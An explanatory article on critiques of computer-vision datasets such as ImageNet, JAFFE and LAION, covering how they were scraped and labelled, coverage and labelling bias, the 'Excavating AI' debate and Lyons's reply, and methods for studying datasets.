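# Critiques of how computer-vision datasets represent bodies, gestures and environments

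## What a computer-vision dataset is and how one is made

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with images and video. Its tasks include naming the objects in a photograph, finding the pedestrians in a street scene and recognising what someone in a clip is doing. Almost all current systems learn to do this from examples. A computer-vision dataset is a large collection of these examples, usually photographs or clips, most often each with a label or a descriptive sentence. Over the past decade, computer scientists, sociologists and artists have argued that the best-known datasets show a narrow range of people, movements and places, and that their labels reflect judgments about what is normal. Much of the argument concerns dataset makers' early decisions, some made with care and some for convenience, which later users of the data inherited.

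A computer represents a colour photograph as three grids of numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Until the early 2000s, programmers mostly wrote rules by hand for finding an ear or a wheel in those grids. As Smits and Wevers (2022) explain in *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, a deep-learning model derives its own rules from labelled examples. In such a model, "cat" corresponds only to regularities in the pictures that somebody labelled with that word.

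### How ImageNet's makers built it

Smits and Wevers read the papers that introduced six influential datasets and found much the same steps in all of them. The makers choose a task, set a category scheme (the list of allowed labels), gather images, pay or persuade people to label them, and evaluate models on the result. The most cited of the six is ImageNet, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues at Princeton announced in 2009.

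The task was object recognition, which means naming the thing in a photograph. In the classification contest that grew out of ImageNet, every photograph has only one correct label, even if it shows a man, a dog and a sofa. Defining the task this way is a decision about what seeing consists of, and Smits and Wevers object that it reduces the meaning of a picture to its nameable parts, whereas a human viewer also draws on context outside the frame.

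Li took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a tree, so that "chair" sits under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to illustrate most of WordNet's roughly 80,000 noun sets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. Their first release had 3.2 million pictures in 5,247 categories, on twelve branches of the tree, including mammals, birds, tools, furniture and fruit. None of these branches was for people, but the makers added categories for them later. By 2011 the database had 21,841 categories and some 14 million images. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) count 2,832 categories of person among the 21,841, of which the makers kept only 158 in a 2021 revision.

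The name "ImageNet" usually refers to the data for the 2012 round of an annual competition, which has 1,000 categories and is smaller than the full ImageNet dataset, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the categories. In 2010 they drew categories at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they dropped some, such as "New Zealand beach", because nobody could draw a box around them. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test whether models could make fine distinctions. The list has not changed since then and includes 120 breeds. Its three categories of person are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

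Other teams chose object categories no more systematically. The Caltech 101 team, working on an earlier dataset, leafed through a dictionary. For MS COCO, a later dataset, the researchers asked children aged four to eight to name the objects around them. The researchers then voted on the candidates.

Deng and colleagues then searched for pictures by typing each category's synonyms into several image search engines. To get more results, they added words from higher up the tree ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This web scraping, the automatic collection of images from websites, yielded more than 10,000 candidates per category, and nobody asked the people in the photographs for consent. According to *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), Li's scripts used tricks with internet addresses to get past the sites'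 defences against scraping.

A dataset made this way can contain only what people had photographed, uploaded and described in words that a search engine could match. Availability also shaped the categories. The makers of Caltech 256 dropped 48 of their 304 planned categories for lack of good pictures, but included the cartoon character Cartman, probably because pictures of him were easy to find. Smits and Wevers add that web content from a given year becomes dated. For example, three of the six datasets they studied have an "iPod" category.

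Only about one search result in ten was correct, so the ImageNet team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid small sums for short online tasks. A worker saw a batch of candidate pictures with a definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the pictures that contained the thing defined. Workers could reject a picture but had no way to question the category. Several people voted on each picture, and categories that caused more disagreement required more votes. Two unopposed yes votes made it 97% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so candidate pictures of Burmese cats went to more voters. Smits and Wevers cite an estimate that about 50,000 workers took part over two years. Dataset papers seldom report what such workers earned. The paper on Visual Genome, another dataset that Li supervised, gives $6 to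 $8 an hour for continuous work, a range that includes the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

To check the cleaning, a separate group of people looked through 80 categories of mammals and vehicles and found 99.7% of the pictures correct. This figure measures only whether a picture shows the thing named, so a category of bridegrooms could score 100% even if every groom came from the same town. The makers also tested for variety by averaging all the pictures in a category into one and measuring the size of the compressed file, since varied pictures average out to a grey blur that takes up little space. They applied this test to elephants, okapis, pandas and platypuses. They took variety to mean differences in pose, viewpoint, position and background, and the test would detect differences among people or places only as far as they changed the pixels.

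### Training, testing and reuse

The last step was to release the data as a benchmark, a fixed dataset and scoring method that researchers use to compare their models. From 2012 the organisers supplied 1,281,167 labelled images for training models and 50,000 for validation, which lets teams check their progress. They also supplied 100,000 test images but withheld the labels. Teams ran their models on these images and submitted the predicted labels for scoring. The separation matters because a model that has only memorised its training images will do badly on new ones.

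A separate test set offers limited protection when its pictures have the same gaps as the training set. Hanna and colleagues give the example of a cat detector trained only on pictures of indoor cats. If the test pictures also show only indoor cats, the detector will score well but miss cats outdoors. ImageNet's test images came from the same kind of search as its training images, and the organisers divided the new pictures between validation and test at random. Whatever the search tended to leave out was therefore likely to be scarce in both the training and test images, and no benchmark score could reveal it.

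The competition made ImageNet famous. In 2011 the leading programs left the right label out of their top five guesses for about 25% of images. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, cut that to 16%, and most of the field switched to neural networks. Researchers kept using the same data because results on a familiar benchmark are easy to compare and publish. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that the most popular 5% of vision datasets in a large public index accounted for as many papers as all the others together. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, found that machine-learning communities concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets from 2015 to 2020, many of them from a handful of elite institutions. ImageNet is still used. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention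 via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), a thesis on network design, has a chapter of experiments on the 1,000-category version.

Scraping followed by checks on Mechanical Turk became the standard way to make a dataset, according to Luccioni in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*. In *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) list projects under the heading "The ImageNet of x", including SpaceNet, MusicNet and Medical ImageNet.

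People also copied the files, which makes errors hard to remove from circulation. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 publicly available models trained on versions of the full database. Thirty-two were trained on a variant that Google made for its own use, and 24 on the 2011 release, which the official site no longer offers. Only one used the 2021 revision, although 20 of the models were newer than that revision.

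Pretraining takes a dataset furthest from its original purpose. Soon after 2012, researchers noticed that a network trained on ImageNet had learned patterns useful for other tasks. A team with a few thousand medical scans, too few to train a network from scratch, could adapt that network instead. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) describes this as a change in what datasets are for. ImageNet had been a task to solve, and it became a stand-in for the visual world in general. A choice about dog breeds in ImageNet in 2012 can therefore be part of the history of a medical-imaging system.

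### Captions in place of categories

Checking pictures one by one does not scale to billions. Google took an intermediate approach with Open Images, downloading nine million openly licensed photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and using an existing classifier to propose the labels. Vision-language models learn from images together with text and can describe a picture or answer questions about it. They need still more data but no fixed list of labels, so their developers scrape images along with whatever words accompany them online. The version of LAION that Liu and He used contains two billion of these image-text pairs, and DataComp contains one billion. Both come from Common Crawl, an organisation that crawls the web.

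Image-text datasets collected from the web replace a committee's 1,000 categories with the words of millions of people who posted pictures online for their own purposes and in their own languages. The makers still choose which parts of the web to draw on and which image-text pairs to discard. LAION's makers aimed to reproduce the accuracy of CLIP, an earlier vision-language model, so one model's performance became the standard for the next model's data. Many of these datasets have no test portion because their makers meant them only for pretraining. Robot developers also collect egocentric video, which is first-person footage from a camera worn by the person doing a task, and someone has to decide whom to film, in which homes and doing which chores.

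### What an average leaves out

Benchmarks usually rank models by a single number, and a single number can conceal a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test has 1,000 images, of which 900 show people from group A and 100 show people from group B. A model gets 2% of the A images wrong and 30% of the B images. That makes 18 errors plus 30, or 48 in all:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

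A reader who sees only "4.8% error" can't tell that the model fails on nearly a third of the pictures of B. Ranking models by average error can also favor one that is worse for B. A second model with 1% errors on A and 35% on B averages 4.4%, so it ranks above the first. If the test contained no pictures of B, the first model's error would be 2% and the problem would not show up at all.

The remedy is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting errors separately for each group. Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial face-analysis systems, is the best-known example. One drawback is that someone must record which group each person in the test belongs to, which again raises the question of who assigns such labels and on what grounds. Another is that error rates for small groups are imprecise. With 30 errors in 100 images, the true rate for B could plausibly lie between about 21% and 40%,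 so a careful tester would want more pictures of B than its share of the population would supply.

### From engineers' worries to social criticism

The people who used datasets were the first to criticise them. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) were concerned with generalisation, which is whether a model works outside the data it learned from. They trained programs to find cars in one dataset and tested them on others. The programs averaged 53.4 out of 100 on their own dataset and 27.5 on the others. The cars differed between datasets, with Caltech 101 favouring side views and ImageNet favouring racing cars. Torralba and Efros also trained a classifier to guess which of twelve datasets a picture came from, and it was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

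Liu and He repeated the guessing game with three huge collections scraped from the web and got 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33.3%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, have since undercut that result. The collections store pictures at different typical sizes, and resizing leaves faint traces that a network can learn. When Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped pictures by content alone, the collections became almost indistinguishable. This is good evidence that large scrapes of the web resemble one another, but they may all lack the same things, so it is not evidence that they resemble the world. Liu and He also separate coverage from social bias, noting that a dataset of indoor furniture covers almost nothing of the world yet is mostly free of stereotypes about people.

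Concern about social bias drew in people from other disciplines. In 2019 the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen published *Excavating AI*, an essay on the politics of training images that also appeared in the journal of the Liverpool Biennial, an art festival. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) observed that researchers had documented a tilt towards white, male and Western subjects but had paid less attention to how the datasets were made and whose values went into them. They proposed writing histories of datasets. The survey *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) also examined the field's habits, including its fixation on benchmark scores. Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021) then wrote a history of ImageNet, *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, which traced the project to the assumptions that more data is better, that meaning can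 be computed, and that the labour of labelling can stay out of sight.

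## What it means to say that a dataset is political

When critics call a dataset political, they mean that somebody chose what to collect and what to call it, could have chosen otherwise, and affected people who had no part in the choice. They often describe the problem as one of "representation", which can refer to four things: coverage (who and what the dataset includes), depiction (how the pictures show them), classification (which categories the makers sort them into) and voice (who makes these decisions). A dataset can do well on one and badly on another. It might include plenty of women but show them mostly smiling, or show everyone fairly but put them in categories with insulting names.

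### Coverage and the choice of population

Coverage is the easiest of the four to measure. A coverage ratio compares a group's share of the dataset with its share of some reference population:

coverage ratio = share of dataset ÷ share of reference population

A ratio of 1 means the group's share of the dataset matches its share of the population, and a lower ratio means the group is underrepresented. The result depends on which population is used for comparison. In a hypothetical example, a company is building a camera system to detect falls in care homes, and 8% of the people in its training dataset are over 65.

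| Reference population | Share over 65 | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the world | 10% | 0.8 |
| Care-home staff, who use the system | 4% | 2.0 |
| Residents, whom the camera watches | 80% | 0.1 |

The dataset has a slightly smaller share of older people than the world population. Its share is twice that of the staff but only a tenth that of the residents. The residents are the right comparison here because they will be the ones lying on the floor if the system misses a fall. A general-purpose dataset such as ImageNet has no particular group of users, so its makers can't tell from the data which population it should match. When ImageNet's makers revised its person categories, they left this choice to users. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) describes their plan for a web tool that would let each user pick a target mix of people.

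A group can also have a good ratio but very few pictures. For example, one that makes up 1% of the population and 1% of a 2,000-picture dataset has a ratio of 1 but only twenty pictures.

A further difficulty is that somebody has to decide who belongs to the group. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) uses models to label perceived gender and race in a dataset of about 400 million image-text pairs. The authors warn that the labels record how a person looks to others, not who the person is, and that automatic labelling can reproduce human annotators' biases on a large scale. They also note that in FACET, which human annotators labelled, fewer than 1% of the perceived gender labels are "nonbinary". A coverage ratio for gender may therefore divide a count guessed from people's appearance by a census count based on what people reported about themselves.

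### How the pictures show people and things

A dataset can contain equal numbers of men and women and still depict them differently. In *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition*, Dominguez-Catena and colleagues (2022) used a model to guess the gender of each face in FER+, a dataset of faces labelled by emotion, and found that 50.1% were female. But women made up only 36.27% of the faces labelled "angry", and men only 38.7% of those labelled "happy". A network trained on FER+ could learn to treat a woman's face as weak evidence of happiness. The figures rely on the model's guesses about gender, but errors in those guesses are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

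Search engines produce a different kind of skew because they put the most distinctive pictures first. Yang and colleagues give the example of "Bahamian". Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that someone is Bahamian, but a search for the word brings up people in traditional Bahamian costume. Similarly, ImageNet's mothers are mostly shown holding children and its beekeepers surrounded by bees. In the 2021 revision, Luccioni and Crawford found only Black men under "rapper" and only men in business suits under "legal representative".

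Animals get similar treatment. In slides for a talk, Hanna (2023) cites the researcher Nicolas Malevé's observation that ImageNet shows trout as an angler's dead trophy and lobster as food. The labels are correct, but a marine biologist would have chosen different images of lobsters than a restaurant critic.

Classification and voice are harder to quantify. UTKFace, a University of Tennessee dataset of about 20,000 faces, codes gender as 0 or 1 and race from 0 to 4, for White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others". Adding thousands of Indigenous Australians would improve its coverage, but they would all still be labelled "Others". Letting them choose the categories would give them a voice in how people are classified.

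### The argument of "Excavating AI"

The best-known argument that such problems go deeper than numbers is the one that Crawford and Paglen made in 2019. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A picture has no fixed meaning of its own.
2. A label fixes one meaning and sets the others aside.
3. The people who fix it have purposes, and the result serves some interests more than others.
4. No dataset can therefore be neutral, and balancing the people in it or deleting the offensive words will not make it so.

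Crawford and Paglen support their claim about meaning with an example from art. René Magritte painted an apple with words denying that it was one, and the words change what a viewer sees. ImageNet labelled a photograph of a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat "snob". To support their claim about purposes, they compare UTKFace's race codes with the categories of apartheid South Africa, where officials assigned people to races partly by appearance and sometimes reassigned them, with grave consequences. They also recall the Black sanitation workers who went on strike in Memphis in 1968 carrying signs that read "I AM A MAN". They argue that struggles for justice have always been partly struggles over who may say what an image means.

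An object-recognition system has only to detect whether a picture contains an apple, not whether the apple stands for lunch, temptation or a computer company. People who disagree about whether there is an apple can usually settle it by looking more closely. Labels for natural things can still be wrong. Luccioni and Rolnick, in *Bugs in the Data*, had ecologists check 13,450 ImageNet pictures of wild animals, and 12% had the wrong label. Many of the 269 animal categories were also ill-defined or overlapped. But calling a label wrong assumes that there is a right one, which an ecologist can often supply.

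"Debtor", another ImageNet category, is different. Whether someone owes money is a fact, but the evidence is in a bank's records, not in the person's face. No records could show that someone is a "loser", because the word is a judgment. Whether someone is a "stranger" depends on who is looking. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge part of this difference. Borrowing from the linguist George Lakoff, they say that "apple" is more noun-like than "light", and "light" more so than "health", and they complain that ImageNet treats all nouns alike. Their complaint is fair, but it undercuts their claim that politics infuses every layer of a dataset, at least if they mean that this applies equally to every category, including "apple".

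An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that models can learn bad categories, so accuracy is not a reliable way to find them. They trained a network to sort pictures into 143 of ImageNet's person categories, with 1,000 pictures of each. Its accuracy was 63.8% on categories that people find easy to picture and 53.0% on the rest, a modest difference. It scored 89% on "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, although no photographs of such people exist. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artefacts, human annotators had approved them, and the network had learned to recognise artefacts. A network could learn "debtor" in the same way, from stock photographers' ideas of what debt looks like. High accuracy would then show only that the pictures resemble one another.

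Almost everything people make serves a purpose, so the fact that a dataset serves one does little to show that it is political. A greengrocer's label serves a purpose and may also be correct. It matters more whom a label affects and whether those people can contest it. Even labelling an apple becomes somewhat political when a packing plant grades the fruit by camera and pays the grower by the grade.

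Taken literally, the step from "not neutral" to "not repairable" is the weakest part of the argument. A list of categories without racial slurs still reflects someone's choices, but it is better than the same list with slurs. Crawford and Paglen deny only that there is an *easy* technical fix, and Luccioni and Crawford later called the removal of many offensive categories an important step. If a dataset is not neutral, however, calling it "better" requires a standard, which people can also dispute.

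IBM's *Diversity in Faces* shows how a dataset can be political. After critics found that its software often failed on darker-skinned faces, the company assembled almost a million photographs from Flickr, aiming for an even spread of skin tone, age, gender and facial structure. It included measurements of skull shape and facial symmetry. Crawford and Paglen object that measuring skulls revives a method of nineteenth-century race science and that greater variety mainly makes surveillance more efficient. The surveillance objection is about how the system is used, so it would hold even if every label were correct.

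### A dataset maker replies

Crawford and Paglen examined JAFFE, a set of photographs of ten Japanese women making facial expressions, to show how a training set works. They wrote that its purpose was to help machines recognise emotions in new pictures. They also found several assumptions in it, including that there are six emotions plus a neutral state and that a face reliably reveals what a person feels. Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE with Miyuki Kamachi and Jiro Gyoba, responded to their critique twice.

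Lyons (2021) gives the more detailed reply in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, calling almost every statement about JAFFE in that part of the essay false. Lyons's team took the photographs in 1996 for a psychology experiment comparing a mathematical model of how faces look with the judgments of human observers. Volunteers from Kyushu University posed each expression three or four times, watching their own reflection and triggering the shutter themselves, and the team made no claim about what they felt. Sixty Japanese women then rated every picture on a five-point scale for all six expressions, so a single face might score high for surprise and moderately for fear. The pictures come with a written warning that no expression is ever purely one emotion.

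The ratings are also evidence against the idea that an expression means the same thing to everyone. When a volunteer posed fear, observers gave "fear" the highest rating only 25% of the time. In a later study by Lyons and others, 82% of Japanese participants saw anger in one of the angry poses, compared with 34% of Americans.

Lyons has a stake in the dispute, but the documentation supports his account of why the team made JAFFE and what the ratings mean. JAFFE's later history is less favourable to him. The computer-vision researcher Zhengyou Zhang suggested using the pictures to train a neural network, which he and Lyons then did. After its release, JAFFE became a common benchmark for programs that classify expressions, though Lyons publicly questioned the value of such work in 2007. Crawford and Paglen therefore described something close to what JAFFE became, but wrongly attributed that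 purpose to its makers. Finding out what the makers intended requires reading their papers or asking them, and Lyons says that Crawford and Paglen did neither.

Lyons's other complaint concerns consent. The JAFFE volunteers had agreed to non-commercial scientific use, but Crawford and Paglen exhibited more than a hundred of the pictures in a 2019 show at the Fondazione Prada in Milan, and JAFFE faces also appeared at a Prada event in a Paris restaurant. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (Lyons, 2020) recounts that visitors' and press photographs of the faces spread online, and that a picture clearly showing one of the women went on sale at Getty Images. Getting it removed took several days of emails and phone calls. Yet "Excavating AI" itself condemns the collection of Flickr pictures without people's knowledge.

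The foundation maintained that the exhibition was non-commercial scientific research, which is hard to believe because tickets and a catalogue were on sale. Crawford said that people who recognised themselves could have their picture taken down, but people have to consent before their pictures are shown. In November 2021 the editor of the journal that had published Crawford and Paglen's article removed one figure from it and replaced part of another because of concerns about copyright and consent.

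None of this refutes the argument about labels. Lyons says he sympathises with Crawford and Paglen's aims, and he goes further than they do on surveillance, writing that repairing the categories would never remove its bias in favour of the watcher.

### What happened to ImageNet's person categories

Crawford and Paglen reached a wide public through ImageNet Roulette, a web app they trained only on ImageNet's pictures of people. Users uploaded a photograph of themselves and got back a label. In the *Wired* article *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, Barber (2019) reports being called a nobody and a psycholinguist. The app called others rape suspects and debtors.

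ImageNet's makers replied that researchers rarely used these labels, since most models were trained on the competition's categories, hardly any of which describe people. That is a good reason not to treat the app as typical of ordinary computer vision. But the reply is incomplete, because the public models in Luccioni and Crawford's survey were trained on the full database, nearly always on versions from before the clean-up.

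The clean-up had begun before the app went viral. The makers took most of the pictures offline in January 2019 and submitted a paper on their method that August. They filtered the person categories in two stages, first by "safety" and then by "imageability":

| Decision | Categories | Pictures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove as unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | slurs, "orphan", "Zen Buddhist" |
| Advise against for training, as non-imageable | 1,081 | 443,547 | "epidemiologist", "vegetarian", "job candidate" |
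| Keep | 158 | 133,697 | "beekeeper", "gymnast", "bridegroom" |

Twelve graduate students judged whether each category was safe. They marked it unsafe if the word was offensive in itself or might offend if misapplied, as with words for religion or sexual orientation. The students saw only the words, although Luccioni and Crawford describe them as judging pictures. Judging only the words helps to explain why graphic pictures remained in categories with harmless names. "Birth" kept a close-up of a woman in labour, and "model" consisted almost entirely of pictures of sexualised women. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that a safe label is only one that isn't offensive, and that it may still be impossible or unethical to infer from a person's looks.

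Imageability, a measure from psycholinguistics, is how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Online workers rated each word from 1 to 5, and the makers kept the words that averaged 4 or more. The median was 2.6. A word that is easy to imagine can still be hard to identify in a photograph. "Daughter" scored 5.0, probably because people thought of a daughter they knew, but a photograph of a woman alone shows nothing about her parents. Yang and colleagues noticed this mismatch and kept the measure because it had an established procedure.

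Luccioni and Crawford think that the whole practice of labelling people in images rests on a mistake they call automated essentialism, which is sorting people into fixed identities by how they look, as though identity were a visible property. They ask why a person hanging up laundry should be labelled a "washerwoman", or a woman with a child a "mother". Labels such as "friend" and "acquaintance" describe a relation to someone who is usually outside the frame. They add that a labeller who assigns an identity exercises power over someone who was never consulted. Their list of remedies includes datasets such as Casual Conversations, whose participants agreed to take part, were paid, and gave their own age and gender.

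The criticism is strongest for labels of race, gender, kinship and character, and weaker for labels that describe what someone is doing. "Gymnast" sounds like an identity, but "person doing a handstand on a beam" describes only an action. Yang and colleagues similarly wonder whether "person interacting with a basketball" would be better than "basketball player". This would not help with "grandmother", which can't be rephrased as an action.

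The criticism may also condemn audits, since an auditor who wants to know whether a system fails women has to sort people by gender too. Whether it does depends largely on what the auditor takes the label to mean. If a system treats people badly because of how they look, perceived race or gender may be the right thing to measure, provided nobody later uses it as a fact about the person. Yang and colleagues had workers label gender, skin colour and age in the remaining pictures, but decided for ethical reasons not to publish those labels directly. Withholding them lowers the risk of misuse but makes them harder for outsiders to check.

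### Who tells the annotators what to see

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) argue in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* that the people who pay annotators contribute more to biased labels than the annotators themselves, whom studies often blame. The researchers spent several weeks at two companies that label pictures for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and interviewed 24 people, including annotators, managers and engineers.

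In Sofia, researchers watched a team label faces for a phone's facial-recognition software. In a short email, the client had instructed annotators to draw a box around each face and choose male or female, an age band, and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. About 98% of the company's workers were refugees from the Middle East, so nearly all of them were applying a list that had no category for people from their own region. The researchers kept asking how anyone could tell these things from a snapshot. The question puzzled Ali, the project manager, who said the work was easy because the email contained all the necessary information.

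When annotators in Buenos Aires were unsure, they seldom settled the question among themselves. It went to a reviewer, then a team leader, the quality department and finally the client. On one project, a potential client let the team invent its own categories for vehicles at a petrol station, but the team tried to guess what the client would want. Miceli and colleagues explain this with the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose a way of sorting the world that everyone then takes for granted. Two of them restate the conclusion in the Lamarr Institute's *Data Annotation for Computer Vision* (2021), writing that differences in power shape datasets "much more than annotators' subjectivities".

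Their fieldwork is good evidence about where categories come from. It is weaker evidence for "much more", because they did not measure how much labels vary between annotators. They also chose companies with clear hierarchies because they expected power to be easier to trace there, so the finding may not apply to websites such as Mechanical Turk. ImageNet's workers had no on-site manager, although they too had no say over the categories.

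Annotators' own habits affect a dataset's labels. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) compares men's and women's faces that show the same muscle movements. In datasets of everyday photographs, a person's gender affected whether their face got the label "happy" or "angry". Datasets collected in controlled laboratory conditions showed no such effect for anger. The researchers found no systematic bias by race, and little sign of gender bias in many of the labels for single muscle movements. They suggest that gender influences annotators when they judge a face as a whole.

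The two findings are compatible. A client who asks annotators to choose between "happy" and "angry" has already ruled out "tired" and "being polite to a photographer", and the annotator's assumptions then affect which of the two labels they pick. Better training for annotators can improve only that choice. For labels such as race, where the main problem is the list of options, Miceli and colleagues are probably right to focus on the client who sets the list.

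### Two hard cases

A dataset of faces can have coverage ratios of 1, meaning that every group's share exactly matches its share of the world's population, and still be bad. This would be true of a dataset in which annotators labelled each face "honest" or "dishonest" by looking at it.

A real dataset, First Impressions, is similar to the imaginary one. It contains videos labelled with people's apparent personality and whether they seem worth inviting to a job interview. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) examined annotators' comparisons between African-American and Caucasian people, and found that 53% favoured the Caucasian person on the interview question. The makers of the imaginary dataset could correct a skew like this by adjusting the labels until exactly a fifth of every group was "dishonest", but each label would still be a stranger's guess about something a face does not show.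 An employer who used the resulting system would still reject honest people, at the same rate in every group.

A defender could say that the labels record first impressions, which are real and worth studying. This argument, much like Lyons's defence of JAFFE, is sound as long as everyone remembers that the labels describe the observer. A company that sells the system as a test of honesty is treating them as facts about the person being judged. The remedy is to drop the labels or the product, since adding more faces would not help.

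The reverse case would be a set of photographs of empty kitchens in one Dutch town, with labels such as "tap" and "kettle". This dataset is very narrow, but it puts nobody in a category, so automated essentialism does not arise. If a robot is to work only in those kitchens, the narrowness is not a problem. If the maker sells the robot in Lagos, it may fail to find the water, and adding pictures of kitchens in Lagos would fix this. Someone would still have to decide whether a bucket with a lid counts as a tap. The answer depends on whose kitchen is treated as normal, and a cook in Lagos could give it.

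The 1,000-category ImageNet has almost no labels for people, but many of its pictures show them. Luccioni and Crawford report that a later check by its makers found at least one face in 17% of the pictures, and 562,626 faces in all. A network can learn from these people even though no label mentions them. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, told Barber that such pictures could teach a model to associate Black people with basketball, or computers with people who are young, white and male. Barber adds that these associations are more likely to have reached widely used models than anything in the notorious person categories. In 2022 the makers released a version with the faces obscured, and models trained on it recognised objects almost as well as those trained on the original. Obscuring faces gives the people in the pictures some privacy, but a network can still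 learn associations from their bodies, clothes and surroundings.

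## How researchers study image and video datasets

Claims about a dataset can rest on different kinds of evidence. If the paper describing a collection of street scenes never mentioned wheelchairs, the omission would be evidence of what the dataset's makers thought worth reporting. Researchers would have to look at the images to find out whether any show wheelchairs, and test a trained model to find out whether it fails to detect the people who use them.

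### Reading what the makers wrote

In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021), all then at Google, coded 114 papers that introduce datasets. Coding means recording answers to the same list of questions for every paper, so that the answers can be counted.

The researchers began with 50,694 computer-vision papers and used their keywords to list tasks, such as pedestrian detection. For each type of task, they picked papers at random, noted which datasets these used, and followed references to other datasets, which gave them a corpus of 487. They kept the 13 datasets with more than 4,000 citations and drew another 100 at random, in proportion to how many datasets dealt with faces, bodies and everything else. The final sample had 113 datasets and 114 papers because ImageNet had two papers.

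The list of questions grew to 95 as they read. It covered matters such as who labelled the pictures and whether the data was still available. The researchers then went back for the language, picking out phrases that implied a judgment about good data, such as "accurate" or "unbiased", and sorting them into themes. They concluded that the field favours four values and neglects, or in their word silences, four others:

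| Favoured | Silenced | Evidence from the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Care: slower collection, with consent and fair pay | Of 63 papers that used human annotators, 4 report whether they were paid |
| Universality | Contextuality: fitting the data to a particular place, time and use | One team calls its age estimator "universal" because its pictures come from the internet |
| Impartiality | Positionality: saying who made the data and how their background shaped it | Of the same 63 papers, 5 describe the annotators' demographics |
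| Model work | Data work: documenting and maintaining the dataset | 97 of 114 papers also present a new algorithm, and one dataset is in an institutional repository |

How makers describe their datasets is often more revealing than the counts. They frequently call their data diverse, but usually mean that the lighting, camera angles or backgrounds vary. Of the 100 datasets that show people, 41 give some information about their demographic mix and five mention an ethics review. The makers of OU-ISIR Gait, a dataset of people walking, attribute some of their system's failures to subjects with a "unique walking style", such as raising their arms higher than most. Another team found that privacy concerns made it hard to obtain pictures of faces before and after plastic surgery, so it scraped them from the web. Scheuerman and colleagues contrast this with CAFE, a set of children's faces whose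 makers got the parents' consent, went through an ethics review and reported who the annotators were.

The counts are more reliable than the themes. One author did most of the coding, and although each of the three checked five papers coded by the others, they did not measure how often two of them would agree when coding independently. Agreement matters less for whether a paper contains a web address (69 did, and 46 of the addresses still worked) than for whether a sentence expresses a belief in universality. The authors accept that computer-vision researchers might describe their own values differently, and they published their codebook and data so that others can check the work.

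Omissions are harder still to interpret. A team that paid its annotators well gets the same code as one that paid them badly if neither mentioned it. Half the sampled papers date from 2011 or earlier, years before researchers proposed standard documentation for datasets, so many teams may have just followed custom. That would not much weaken Scheuerman and colleagues' claim, which is about the customs of a discipline. But their numbers can't show how any one team treated people, and they are weak evidence about practice in the 2020s.

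A further objection is that papers may not show what researchers actually did. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that scholars of science have long found a gap between what scientists write down and what they do in the laboratory. Researchers can narrow this gap by observing the work, as Miceli and colleagues observed it at the two annotation companies. Engdahl, in *Pixels and Weights*, a dissertation at Lund University, used laboratory ethnography to study computer-vision scientists, including how they adapt ready-made models to local needs. The research project Knowing Machines instead interviewed 18 dataset creators about what it calls the "messy and contingent realities" of the work. Fieldwork and interviews can reveal decisions that were left out of papers, but they cover few teams and depend on people who still remember the work. For a dataset from 1996, the paper may be the best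 record left. Researchers can also review large numbers of papers, and they have since used a similar method to study the literature on motion capture, the recording of body movement as data.

### Tracing where the assumptions came from

A survey of 114 papers shows what is common but not how it became common. To learn how, Hanna and colleagues use genealogy, a kind of history associated with the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it to show how ideas about sexuality that seem natural took shape through particular sciences and institutions. They treat a dataset as infrastructure, which people stop noticing once it works, like a sewer or a library catalogue. They read the main texts about ImageNet's creation and influence and ask what the writers had to take for granted.

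One assumption they found was that the labour of labelling can stay out of sight. In a 2011 talk, Fei-Fei Li calculated that one person checking two images a second, day and night, would need 19 years to clean ImageNet. Mechanical Turk reduced this to about two years by spreading the work over many people. The calculation is sensible engineering, but it treats the annotators as a quantity of time. Smits and Wevers report that a year earlier, in another presentation, Li had asked whether the project was "exploiting chained prisoners". The person in charge therefore knew about the labour and had doubts about it, yet most accounts of what the models could do gave it little attention. This sort of history can add what the finished dataset leaves out, in this case both the calculation and the doubts.

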